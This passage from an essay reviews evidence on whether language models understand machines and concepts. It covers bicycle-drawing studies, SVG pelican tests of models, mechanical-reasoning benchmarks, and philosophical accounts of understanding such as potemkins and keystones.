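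The experts, most of whom cycled every week, made few errors, so the instructions were clear and the task was not too hard. The last group, non-experts who had a real bicycle to look at, did about as well as the experts, so they could draw well enough and were trying. Lawson takes this as support for the psychologist Kevin O'Regan's idea that people use the world as an "outside memory" and don't store what they can see by looking. Some participants in this group took the wrong lesson from their success, and one wrote that they had realised they knew more about bicycles than they thought.

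The drawing and the choices barely affected people's self-ratings. The average went from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, and neither drop was statistically significant. Among the experts it rose from 5.4 to 5.6. People who rated themselves higher did make fewer errors, but the correlations were only between −0.29 and −0.48, so the ratings accounted for 8% to 23% of the variation in errors. The ratings may have fallen so little partly because people can finish a wrong drawing without noticing the mistake. Someone explaining how a zip works notices when they get stuck, but someone who loops the chain around both wheels can still complete the drawing and may be satisfied with it.

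Two limits matter for the comparison with models. Lawson did not ask anyone to explain a bicycle in words, so her results can't show whether people draw worse than they explain. Her test also mixes memory for how a bicycle looks with knowledge of how it works. A person could pick the right picture from visual memory alone, and someone with a poor visual memory could still work out that a chain around both wheels would interfere with steering. The second group got a hint that encouraged them to work this out, but half of them still drew the chain in the wrong place.

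An informal collection of drawings supports the same conclusion. The designer Gianluca Gimini asked people aged 3 to 88 to draw a bicycle from memory on a blank sheet. *What Imperfect Sketches of Bicycles Tell Us About Our Memories* (Dunne, 2016) reports that only about a quarter of the nearly 400 drawings were accurate.

### A pelican on a bicycle

A language model that produces only text can draw by writing the picture as code. An SVG file lists shapes and their positions, and a browser turns the list into an image. For example, the drawing that Claude Sonnet 5 produced for the software developer Simon Willison in June 2026 starts with a line for the ground, running from (0, 250) to (400, 250) on a canvas 400 units wide and 300 high.

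In October 2024, Willison began using such drawings to compare models (*Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). He gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose this subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file already existed for a model to learn from. In a drawing by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bicycle was two circles joined by a triangle, and the bird's legs dangled in the air.

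Willison has repeated the test on new models ever since, and the bicycles have improved a great deal. The table gives his comments on drawings from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Month in 2026 | What Willison liked about the bicycle and riding position | Fault he noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Correct shape | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Correct frame, feet touching the pedals, chain in the right place | None |
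| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | October | Frame the right size, feet on the pedals | Both pedals in front of the frame |
| Muse Wonder | October | Shape otherwise acceptable | One bar missing |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Accurate frame, a foot on each side | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Good frame, feet on the pedals | Both legs on the same side |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October | Correct frame, feet and pedals on either side | None |
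| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Good frame, legs correctly placed | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | Unusual but workable design | None |

These comments are not equivalent to a score on Lawson's test. Willison usually gets one drawing at each of several reasoning levels, which set how much text the model generates before answering, and then shows one he likes. He looks at the frame and legs much more than the chain. Some attempts produce no image, as when Claude Fable 5.2 used 128,000 tokens thinking at its highest reasoning level.

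The fault Willison mentions most is a rider with both legs on one side of the frame. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026), he found that GPT-6 Astra drew much better pelicans than the GPT-5.6 models, but reliably put a leg on each side only at its highest reasoning level. This could be a mistake about riding, but it may instead come from the order in which the model writes the shapes. Later shapes in an SVG file cover earlier ones, so the code for the far leg has to come before the code for the frame, and the code for the near leg after it. A model that writes the whole bicycle and then the whole bird will put both legs in front, even if it has no false belief about how people sit on a bicycle.

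The quality of the drawing is also only loosely related to a model's general ability. In April 2026, Willison got a better pelican drawing from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run on his laptop, than from Claude Opus 4.7, a much more capable model.

### Practice on a famous prompt

Willison's original reason for choosing the prompt no longer holds, because the test is now well known, including to developers. A pelican on a bicycle appears in OpenAI's video for developers, as Willison noticed in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers* (2026). A developer could have trained a model on this very picture, and a good drawing would then be weak evidence that the model could draw any other machine.

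Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested this in July 2026 by varying the animal and the vehicle. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, drew every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times each, making 1,008 pictures in total. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each picture from 1 to 5. If developers had trained on the famous prompt, the pelican on a bicycle should have ranked high, but it came 42nd of the 48 combinations.

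A low rank doesn't rule out practice, since bicycles are harder to draw than boats and a model could have practised and still done badly. Castillo therefore estimated how much better each model did on pelicans, on bicycles and on the combination than the other models' results would predict. Only one of the 21 estimates passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, with Gemini 3.5 Flash drawing somewhat better bicycles than expected. If there were no real effects, 21 independent tests would still have a 66% chance of producing at least one such result (1 − 0.95²¹).

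Castillo's evidence counts against heavy practice on this one picture, but it can't exclude a modest benefit, because the estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. It also can't detect practice at SVG drawing in general, which Castillo notes Google openly works on, because that would raise a model's scores on all 48 combinations. General practice is less of a problem for Willison's purposes, since a model that has learned to draw everything well does have the ability to draw. It's still a problem for inferring mechanical understanding from a drawing, because a model could learn where bicycle parts usually go without learning what they do.

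The judging model found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of Castillo's bicycle pictures. This figure is not comparable to Lawson's 44%, because the judge considered seats and handlebars as well as frames and pedals, the models started from an empty canvas, and nobody checked how often the judge was right.

### Bad coordinates or a bad idea

Lawson's participants could see what they were drawing, but a model answering Willison's prompt writes coordinates without seeing the picture they produce. It may therefore draw a chain that misses the back wheel because it controls coordinates poorly, and it might place the chain correctly in any other format.

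Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, give the best evidence that the format matters. They had models design machines in Besiege, a computer game in which players build vehicles and catapults from standard parts. A physics simulator ran each machine and measured, for example, how far it threw a boulder. The game's own file format gives each part a position and a rotation, and a small error leaves parts unconnected. Zhang and colleagues also gave models a format in which each new part attaches to a named face of an earlier one. Models did substantially better with this format than with the game's own, so part of their failure with the game's format came from the format itself rather than from a poor understanding of machines.

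Attachments did not remove the problem. Some models described a reasonable mechanism and then wrote a program for a machine that did not work that way, with a wheel facing the wrong direction or a part attached to the wrong neighbour. Zhang and colleagues gave models a plan written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested. The machines then looked more like the intended mechanism and often performed better, but many construction errors remained. A model may know that a catapult needs a lever and a counterweight and still be unable to put them together. This is an explanation-use gap, but it involves spatial assembly as much as knowledge of causes.

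Feedback from the simulator helped the models more when it described what had gone wrong, such as a projectile that was never released or a part that broke, than when it gave only a score. In a small comparison, people new to the game also struggled to build good machines. They alternated between planning, quick trials and complete redesigns, while the models mostly kept adjusting their first idea.

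*Perception Before Simulation* (November 2026) describes a test in which a model turns sketches of mechanical systems into simulation code.

Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct had to write code for eight systems, each drawn by hand in three versions. It got two of the eight right in every version when it went straight from sketch to code, and between six and eight right when it first wrote down what the sketch contained. The poor first result therefore reflected trouble reading the sketch more than trouble modelling the machine.

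Two of Lawson's controls carry over to drawings by models. Instead of asking for a drawing, a researcher can show a model four pictures and ask which has the chain in the right place. If the model chooses correctly but draws badly, the problem is with its drawing. A researcher can also render the model's code, show it the image and let it revise. People can see what they are drawing, so this is a fairer comparison with Lawson's first group than having the model draw without seeing the result. Showing the model a photograph of a bicycle would correspond to her last group, and success would reveal little about what the model knew beforehand.

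### Predicting motion

A person or model can draw a machine correctly from having seen many similar drawings, but that exposure helps less in predicting what an unfamiliar machine will do.

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested whether models could predict the mechanical advantage of a pulley system, which is the distance someone pulls the rope divided by the distance the load rises. An advantage of 2 halves the force needed but doubles the length of rope pulled. They gave models 810 diagrams, written as drawing code, with advantages from 1 to 5, and added pulleys that only redirect the rope so that models couldn't get the answer by counting pulleys. The models dated from 2023 and 2024. The best, GPT-4o, was right 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. Its estimates rose with the true values, but the number of pulleys was the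 best predictor of them. The models seem to have used the count as a shortcut, which works moderately well because systems with more pulleys usually have a higher advantage.

Robertson and Wolff then ran a test similar to Lawson's picture choice. Models saw the code for two systems and had to say which had the greater mechanical advantage. When one system was a random jumble of parts, four models averaged 80.7% correct. When one system was instead properly connected but arranged so that pulling the rope put no force on the load, the two models still available averaged 50.8%, about chance.

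The difference between these results suggests caution in using picture choice as a control, because a model can reject a jumble just for looking wrong. Only the second kind of alternative, which looks normal, requires tracing the rope. Lawson's wrong chains were of this kind, since each was on an otherwise normal bicycle. Robertson and Wolff also found correct choices with wrong reasons. In one case GPT-4 picked the working system on the grounds that it had more pulleys, though both systems had three. Robertson and Wolff compared the models with chance, not with people reading the same code, a task most people would find very hard.

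Two small models got most such problems wrong even with pictures. *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems* (Ansah, Banerjee and Ghimire, 2026) tested two models from 2025 on 30 practice questions for the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, which employers give to job applicants. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 46.67% right and Gemma-3-4B got 36.67%. The questions had three to five options, so Gemma did little better than guessing.

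One question asked which of two gears, A or B, turns faster. A middle gear turned two equal small gears, one on each side. The left one was fixed to a larger gear, A, and the right one was B. Where gears mesh, their rims move at the same speed v, and a gear of radius r turns at v/r, so the two small gears turn equally fast. A turns with the small gear it is fixed to, so A and B also turn equally fast. Both models chose B. Gemma correctly stated that a large gear makes a smaller one meshing with it spin faster. That statement would earn a mark in an exam, but Gemma applied it as if A drove B, and the two don't mesh.

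Ansah and colleagues attribute most of the errors to faulty reasoning (12 for Gemma and 10 for Qwen) and the rest to missed details in the picture (7 for Gemma and 6 for Qwen). Each model also reached two correct answers through incorrect reasoning, so a score based only on answers slightly overstates how well the models reasoned.

Models can also misidentify motion they are shown. *MechVerse* (2026) tried to use models to label moving parts in animations of machines. One animation showed a cam and follower, in which a rotating, irregularly shaped wheel pushes a rod up and down. The models labelled the cam as moving in a straight line, even when they had the video. Such mistakes were common enough that two people with mechanical engineering backgrounds labelled every clip.

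Some failures to predict how a machine moves may come from a general difficulty with rotation rather than a poor understanding of machines. According to *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), several small and mid-sized models could read an image and a rotated copy of it when shown both, but could almost never predict from the original what the rotated copy would show. A model with this weakness would struggle with a turning gear even if it understood how gears work, so a fair test of mechanical prediction should include a plain rotation task for comparison.

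### Machines described in full and machines to invent

Stronger models did much better on a different kind of task. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models written descriptions of pendulums, slider-cranks, simple vehicles and other systems. A slider-crank turns rotation into back-and-forth motion, like a piston engine run in reverse. The models had to write code that simulated each system, and a program compared the parts, connections and resulting motion with an expert's version. On systems of rigid bodies, the best proprietary model succeeded 91.4% of the time and the best model with downloadable weights 86.0%. The proprietary models were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. Systems with flexible parts were considerably harder.

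These scores count against any general claim that models can talk about machines but can't use that knowledge. However, the simulator calculates the motion, so the scores do not show that a model can predict motion by itself. The descriptions also supplied much of the structure. For a Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls that click against each other, the description included the position of every ball and the length of its suspension. The model had to translate the mechanism into code, which requires keeping track of what is connected to what, but it did not have to devise the mechanism.

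In November 2026, *MechBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues) tested both kinds of ability on parallel mechanisms, in which several jointed limbs connect a base to a moving platform, as in many flight simulators. Of its questions, 1,791 covered terms, theory and standard calculations. For example, a mechanism with 10 independent joint motions can move in 3 ways if connecting the limbs makes 7 of those motions dependent. Another 550 questions required a full analysis or a design, and a program checked the answers.

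| Model in Xia and colleagues | Knowledge and theory | Analysis and design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.12 | 59.68 |
| MechGPT | 62.35 | 18.30 |

Xia and colleagues made MechGPT by further training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on papers and textbooks about mechanisms. The training raised the model's scores on most tasks, but its score on completing a partly specified mechanism fell from 51.90 to 25.02.

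The gap between the columns exists partly because the analysis and design questions are harder, as they would be for people too. Xia and colleagues do not report how engineers score on either set of questions. On 214 questions about how a platform can move, GPT-5.6 Sol always gave the correct number and kinds of motion, but it specified the exact axes and directions correctly only 23.8% of the time. No model earned any credit on the 35 tasks that required designing a mechanism to follow a set path. Those tasks were possible, since the reference designs all passed the same checks.

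The pattern resembles the one in Besiege. Models do well when they name a type of mechanism or motion, or when the text supplies the layout, but worse when they must work out a layout that satisfies several geometric conditions at once. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer the strongest model available, so the measured gap may already be out of date.

### One chain, three tasks

None of these studies has a model explain a familiar machine, draw it and predict the effect of changing it. The example of a bicycle chain shows how the three answers could be interpreted together.

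A good description of a bicycle's drive includes the path from the pedals and their toothed ring, along the chain, to the smaller toothed wheel at the back, and the effect of the two sizes. The chain moves past both toothed wheels at the same speed, so the number of back-wheel turns per pedal turn is the number of front teeth divided by the number of back teeth. With 44 teeth at the front and 22 at the back, the back wheel turns twice for each turn of the pedals.

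A simple drawing of a bicycle can have the back wheel centred at (100, 200), the front wheel at (300, 200) and the pedals at (190, 200). The ring at the pedals has a radius of 15, and the toothed wheel at the back has a radius of 8. Two lines are enough for the chain, with the upper one running from (190, 185) to (100, 192) and the lower one from (190, 215) to (100, 208). If a model ends both lines at x = 112 instead of x = 100, the chain stops slightly short, which looks like poor control of coordinates. If it ends them at x = 300, the chain reaches the front wheel exactly. An error that precise suggests that the model is wrong about which wheel the chain connects to, and having it choose among four pictures would help to confirm this.

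Now suppose the chain loops around both wheels. If it misses the pedals, pedalling does nothing. If it also passes around the ring at the pedals, the bicycle can move in a straight line, but the chain interferes with steering. Assume for simplicity that the steering axis is vertical and passes through the centre of the front wheel, with the chain a distance d to its right. Turning the handlebars left by an angle δ then moves the front toothed wheel forward by d sin δ. With d = 4 cm and δ = 30°, that is 2 cm. A bicycle chain can't stretch that far, so it would stop the handlebars from turning or come off. Turning right would slacken it.

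A model that explains and predicts correctly but draws a chain ending at 112 probably understands the mechanism and lacks control of the drawing. A model that explains and draws correctly but expects the altered bicycle to steer normally could have learned its explanation from a standard text and its drawing from a standard picture. A correct prediction could also be memorized, since Lawson's paper has been public for twenty years and mentions that the chain would have to stretch. A researcher can guard against this by moving the chain to the left side of the bicycle and asking which way the rider can no longer steer. The correct answer is then "to the right", which a model can't work out if it only remembers that chains don't stretch.

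## When a correct explanation is evidence of understanding

A teacher who hears a pupil explain a rule correctly seldom checks every case the rule covers. Mancoridis and colleagues identified what must be true of people for this shortcut to be safe, and argued that it may be false of language models. Their experiments, in which a model explains a concept and then has to use it, are based on this argument.

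### Keystones and potemkins

The argument deals with concepts that work as rules, such as the haiku, a poem whose three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to strings that are valid under that interpretation and 0 to the others. One interpretation, c, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. Every member of H except c is a way for a person to misunderstand haikus.

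Nobody can compare a person's interpretation with c on every string. But Mancoridis and colleagues note that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. A keystone is a set of such questions. Any interpretation in H that agrees with c on the whole set must be c, and if any question were removed, some incorrect human interpretation would also pass.

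Let M be the set of interpretations a model might have. If an interpretation in M agrees with c on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere, the strings on which they differ are potemkins. The name refers to the false village fronts that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

A toy example has only four strings. Ann thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Ben thinks any three lines with 17 syllables in total make a haiku. These are the only human misreadings, and the model misreads the concept differently from both.

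| String | Correct | Ann | Ben | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 6, 6 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The definition is a keystone by itself, because Ann and Ben both reject it. The 5-7-5 and 6-6-5 poems together form another keystone, as do the 5-8-5 and 6-6-5 poems, because Ann gets one poem in each pair wrong and Ben gets the other wrong. The model judges the definition correctly, which would be enough to show that a person understands what a haiku is. But it then classifies the 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, which makes that poem a potemkin.

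Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test of models if M = H, but the argument needs only that M lies within H, so that models make no mistake that people wouldn't make. For example, if the model could misread haikus only in Ann's way, M would be smaller than H and every keystone would still work. A particular keystone can work even when this condition fails. The model in the table has a misreading that no person has, but an exam made up of the 5-8-5 and 6-6-5 poems would still reveal it. A potemkin therefore shows that the exam the model passed was a bad test of that model, but another exam that is no better at testing people might have been a good one.

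### Memorised definitions and careless mistakes

Nobody has listed the members of H for a real concept, and a definition may not be a keystone. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much, and that the framework includes no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone. In an earlier version of their paper, Mancoridis and colleagues accepted a person's definition of a haiku on its own. In the published version they would also want a few examples, but their main experiment still treats a definition as the keystone.

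The idea survives if "no person" becomes "few people". Let E be a correct explanation and U be understanding. By Bayes' theorem,

P(U | E) = P(E | U) P(U) / [P(E | U) P(U) + P(E | not U) P(not U)]

If a correct explanation is a true keystone, no one who lacks understanding can give it, so it proves understanding. Suppose instead that half of a class understands haikus, and that 90% of those pupils define them correctly, while 20% of the others have memorized the definition. A correct definition then raises the probability that a pupil understands from 50% to 82%. Now suppose that a model understands half the concepts on a list, and that it correctly defines 98% of those and 90% of the others. A correct definition then raises the probability that it understands the concept only from 50% to 52%. These figures are invented, but they show that the most important quantity is how often a model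 correctly explains something it does not understand.

Careless mistakes are also a problem, because someone who knows the 5-7-5 rule but miscounts one line could give the same four answers as the model in the table. An interpretation in this framework records answers without the reasons for them, so it can't distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how well someone uses it on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) stress that either can occur without the other. A student can do well by cheating without knowing the material, or know it and fail because of anxiety. They consider it biased to treat people's failures as slips and models' failures as incompetence without a reason for the difference.

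Models can fail tests for reasons that people don't. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, without direct access to its letters, so a wrong count is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that couldn't answer in the format a psychological test required, but the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers suggested that it had the ability being tested.

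These excuses don't explain every failure. Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then proposed 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. The way the model receives text is unlikely to explain this error, because the numbers are short and the arithmetic is trivial.

### Understanding as answering questions

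Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding without making assumptions about how people or models go wrong. They describe a domain by a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a function that scores each answer from 0 (ridiculous) to 1. An agent, human or machine, understands the domain if its average score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is below a very low limit.

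They mean this as a definition of understanding, not only a test for it. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that a concept consists entirely of its conceivable practical effects. On their view, an agent that answers well enough across the domain understands it, and looking inside the agent would add nothing.

An examiner can't ask every question but can draw some at random. If an agent's true error rate is 5%, the probability that it answers n independent random questions without a mistake is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So if the agent answers all 59 random questions correctly, the examiner can rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. This holds however many questions the domain contains and whatever kind of misunderstanding the agent might have.

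In the haiku example, the model is wrong about one of the four strings, the 5-8-5 poem. Eleven random draws would include it with a probability of 96%. A keystone can show whether Ann or Ben understands with one question, but only because the examiner already knows how people go wrong. Random sampling takes more questions but works on anyone.

Testing becomes much more expensive when the mistakes are rare. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting the limit on ridiculous answers so that an agent has a 95% chance of completing a 100-question test without giving one. That allows about one ridiculous answer in 1,950. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets this limit, an examiner would need 5,841 answers in a row with no ridiculous ones. Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend about 10,000 questions. If it costs $10 for a person to check each answer, the test would cost $100,000.

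The guarantee covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Suppose 1% of the questions in a pool about bicycles concern altered bicycles, such as one with a chain around both wheels, and a model gets exactly those wrong. It still has a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of a perfect score on 59 questions. If the pool contains no altered bicycles, even a million correct answers give no guarantee about them. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks: a model that scores 95% on a sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam, but this guarantees nothing about other uses of the concept. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also worry that people writing a list of questions will leave out some that seem too obvious to ask, but doubt that this would matter much.

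An explanation can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. If an agent multiplies two numbers and gives the procedure it used, the examiner can credit it with the answers to many other multiplications. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a domain that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the agent has explained how it multiplies, only the literature half remains uncertain, so the same number of further questions leaves half as much uncertainty about its overall average. Since uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, each literature question then gives as much information as four questions from the original mixture.

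An explanation earns this credit only if it gives an explicit procedure, such as a program, an equation or a lookup table, rather than a plausible paragraph. The calculation also assumes that the agent used the procedure it gives and would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. A false self-explanation would violate the first assumption, and an explanation-use gap would violate the second, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham call even more optimistic than the first. An explanation can stand in for answers to unasked questions only if the agent does what it explains, and nobody can establish that from the explanation alone.

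Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain, mainly because the models still occasionally gave ridiculous answers. Under their definition, that conclusion could change as models improve and could differ between domains.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a different measurable definition, based on whether an agent's answers to logically related questions are consistent. If a model puts the probability of rain at 70% and the probability of no rain at 50%, a gambler could combine bets against it to profit whatever the weather. The paper measures understanding by how little an agent exposes itself to such bets. Perfect consistency takes more computation than any real agent can manage, so understanding is a matter of degree. A test of consistency alone would miss Ann's misunderstanding of haikus, because her wrong answers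 are perfectly consistent.

### Whether models understand anything at all

Deflationists think that words like "understanding" are inappropriate for language models, partly because a simpler account will do. A model learns to predict the next token, and it could do much of that with a large enough record of which words tend to follow which. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues against the deflationary view, which it describes as treating language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. The deflationary view would easily explain potemkins, because training text contains many definitions of a haiku but probably doesn't contain the half-finished haiku that a researcher has just written.

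Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if someone has the right intentions in using them, and that models have no such intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and what she has said depends on which she had in mind. The argument also applies to unambiguous words, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to many possible languages, and only a speaker's intentions can settle which conventions apply.

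Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. So even if they are right, a mechanic who reads a model's account of a bicycle's gears still needs to know whether it will help with the repair. Their premise that models lack intentions is also open to challenge. They support it partly by saying that models train only on text, but some also train on images.

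At the other extreme, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", as *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them. Grzankowski and colleagues claim much less. They defend attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models in some cases, but urge more caution about consciousness. They start from Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. We would infer that the pen-pal had a mind without ever seeing them, so it would be arbitrary to withhold that inference just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. On this view, a model that converses sensibly deserves the benefit of the doubt until someone finds a reason to withdraw it.

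One such reason might be that the model fails on related tasks, as when a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The potemkin argument has this form. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Bible story is about Noah. Nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions.

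Another reason might be the model's history, since a system trained on human writing would sound like a person whether or not it had a mind. This raises the probability that a model without understanding would give a good explanation, which weakens the pen-pal argument considerably but doesn't show that understanding is absent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the debate, describes the usual reply that training for a simple goal can produce complicated abilities that serve it. For example, natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced eyes. Beckmann and Queloz point to networks that seemed merely to have memorised their training examples and then, after much further training, abruptly began to get new examples right.

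*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines understanding in a way that could apply to both people and machines. A system understands some property of a thing if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities in the thing, has a stable connection to it and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than a full list would and to make predictions clearly better than chance. On this account, a network understands addition if it has found a compact rule, but not if it has only memorised a thousand sums. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often qualify, but that their understanding is "fractured" into pieces that each work locally, with few general principles connecting them. He doesn't apply the account to language models, which would mean asking whether a model understands language,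 and then separately whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world.

Many people who build or use models think it is pointless to ask whether a model understands. Queloz and Beckmann observe that people act on this view more often than they defend it in print, but there is a good argument for it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and its results justified their trust. If two models gave the same answers to every question anyone would ever ask, it would make no practical difference which one "really" understood.

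Users have to decide whether to trust a model on questions it hasn't yet answered. Queloz and Beckmann argue that users can't do this without something very like the concept of understanding. A user might check whether the model's answers correctly track how interventions would change the real system, whether they stay the same when the question is reworded, whether they fit with its other answers, or whether they come from a general rule. Philosophers have proposed each of these properties as what understanding consists of. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument, because anyone who gives up the concept of understanding ends up bringing it back under another name.

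The argument works well against indifference but less well against deflationists, who could accept the distinctions and still object to the word "understanding". An engineer, for example, uses similar checks to tell a good computer simulation of a bridge from a bad one, but doesn't think either simulation understands bridges.

### Separate mechanisms for separate abilities

Queloz and Beckmann think that the concept of understanding is indispensable but needs changing before it fits language models. The ordinary concept suggests that a person's ability to explain, carry out, predict and diagnose comes from a single thing in the mind. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others rely on crude rules of thumb. Nobody presides, and at the end the jury has to return one verdict.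 They call this condition polyphony, after the many independent voices that the critic Mikhail Bakhtin found in Dostoevsky's novels.

Queloz and Beckmann say a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates sound internal machinery and that machinery controls the output. Machinery is sound if its structure roughly matches the structure of the subject, and if it would therefore be reliable when allowed to control the answer. Several mechanisms may produce an output together, and different ones may do so on different occasions. This definition separates two properties that a test score combines. The depth of a model's understanding is how accurate and general its machinery is, and its hold is how dependably that machinery controls what the model does.

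They therefore read the ABAB example differently from Mancoridis and colleagues. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and correctly judged that its own line didn't rhyme, so there is something behind the false front. Its failure to write a rhyming line has several possible causes, and the behaviour alone can't show which is right:

- The model has no sound machinery for writing rhymes, and needs more pretraining.
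- It has the machinery, but the request didn't activate it, or activated it wrongly. Post-training may be enough to fix this.
- The machinery worked, but less reliable mechanisms outweighed it. Post-training may help here too.
- The model had too little room to work in, and would do better if it could generate more text before answering.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) compares language models to patients who can describe an action but can't perform it. It attributes this gap to separate internal pathways for explaining a procedure and executing it, with no automatic connection between them.

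Recent results show that the gap between stating a rule and applying it depends heavily on the task. *ICLWorld* (2026) tested agents that had to follow a rule while operating a computer or a robot. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of questions about the rule in the computer tasks and 98.0% in the robot tasks, yet agents identified the rule and then failed to carry it out in 53–69% of cases. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), the same model applied a newly defined sense of a word in 99.8% of 1,244 written questions. Operating a robot takes many skills besides grasping a rule, so the failures in *ICLWorld* can't all be failures to apply what the agent understood.

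Polyphony, the presence of many separate mechanisms in a model, does not by itself imply that the model will fail to do what it explains, because the mechanisms could all agree. Most of the evidence from inside models that Queloz and Beckmann cite also comes from fairly small ones. They treat it as showing what networks of this kind can contain, and leave open how much the ability to explain differs from the ability to do in the largest models.

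### Whether these abilities go together in people

These arguments depend heavily on a contrast between people and models. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument requires that people who explain a concept correctly can also use it, and Queloz and Beckmann's requires that the two abilities go together more reliably in people than in models. Queloz and Beckmann call the correlation in people "imperfect, but noteworthy" and give no figure for it.

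The illusion of explanatory depth is less direct evidence against the claim than it seems. The standard experiment measures how well people think they understand a device and doesn't test whether they can use what they have explained. The participants whose ratings drop the most have often just failed to explain the device, so they are poor examples of people who explain something well but can't apply it.

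Lawson's non-experts show the opposite gap, since almost all had learned to ride a bicycle but many drew the chain in the wrong place. They are not counterexamples to keystones, which only require that people who can explain something can also use it.

People who have learned an explanation by heart can give it correctly without understanding it. Philosophers widely agree that this is possible, because someone can have a correct explanation and be unable to draw any conclusions from it. The illusion of explanatory depth makes such cases more plausible, since a person with fragmentary knowledge may be able to recite a rule but not apply it. Queloz and Beckmann note that years after a class, a person may remember only disconnected pieces of Kepler's laws of planetary motion and have to work with pen and paper until the pieces fit together. If people can both explain and apply a rule partly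 because they have time and paper, a fair comparison should also give models time and space to work.

How much an explanation reveals about a person's understanding also depends on what they are explaining. Many schoolchildren memorise the definition of a haiku, so reciting it is weak evidence that they could write one. Hardly anyone memorises how a zip works, so a person who explains it well has probably worked it out or looked closely at a zip. A language model has trained on many explanations of both. It would give better evidence of understanding by explaining something new, for which it has no standard explanation to repeat, such as a bicycle with the chain on the wrong side and a second set of pedals at the back.

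## Explaining a thing and then using the explanation

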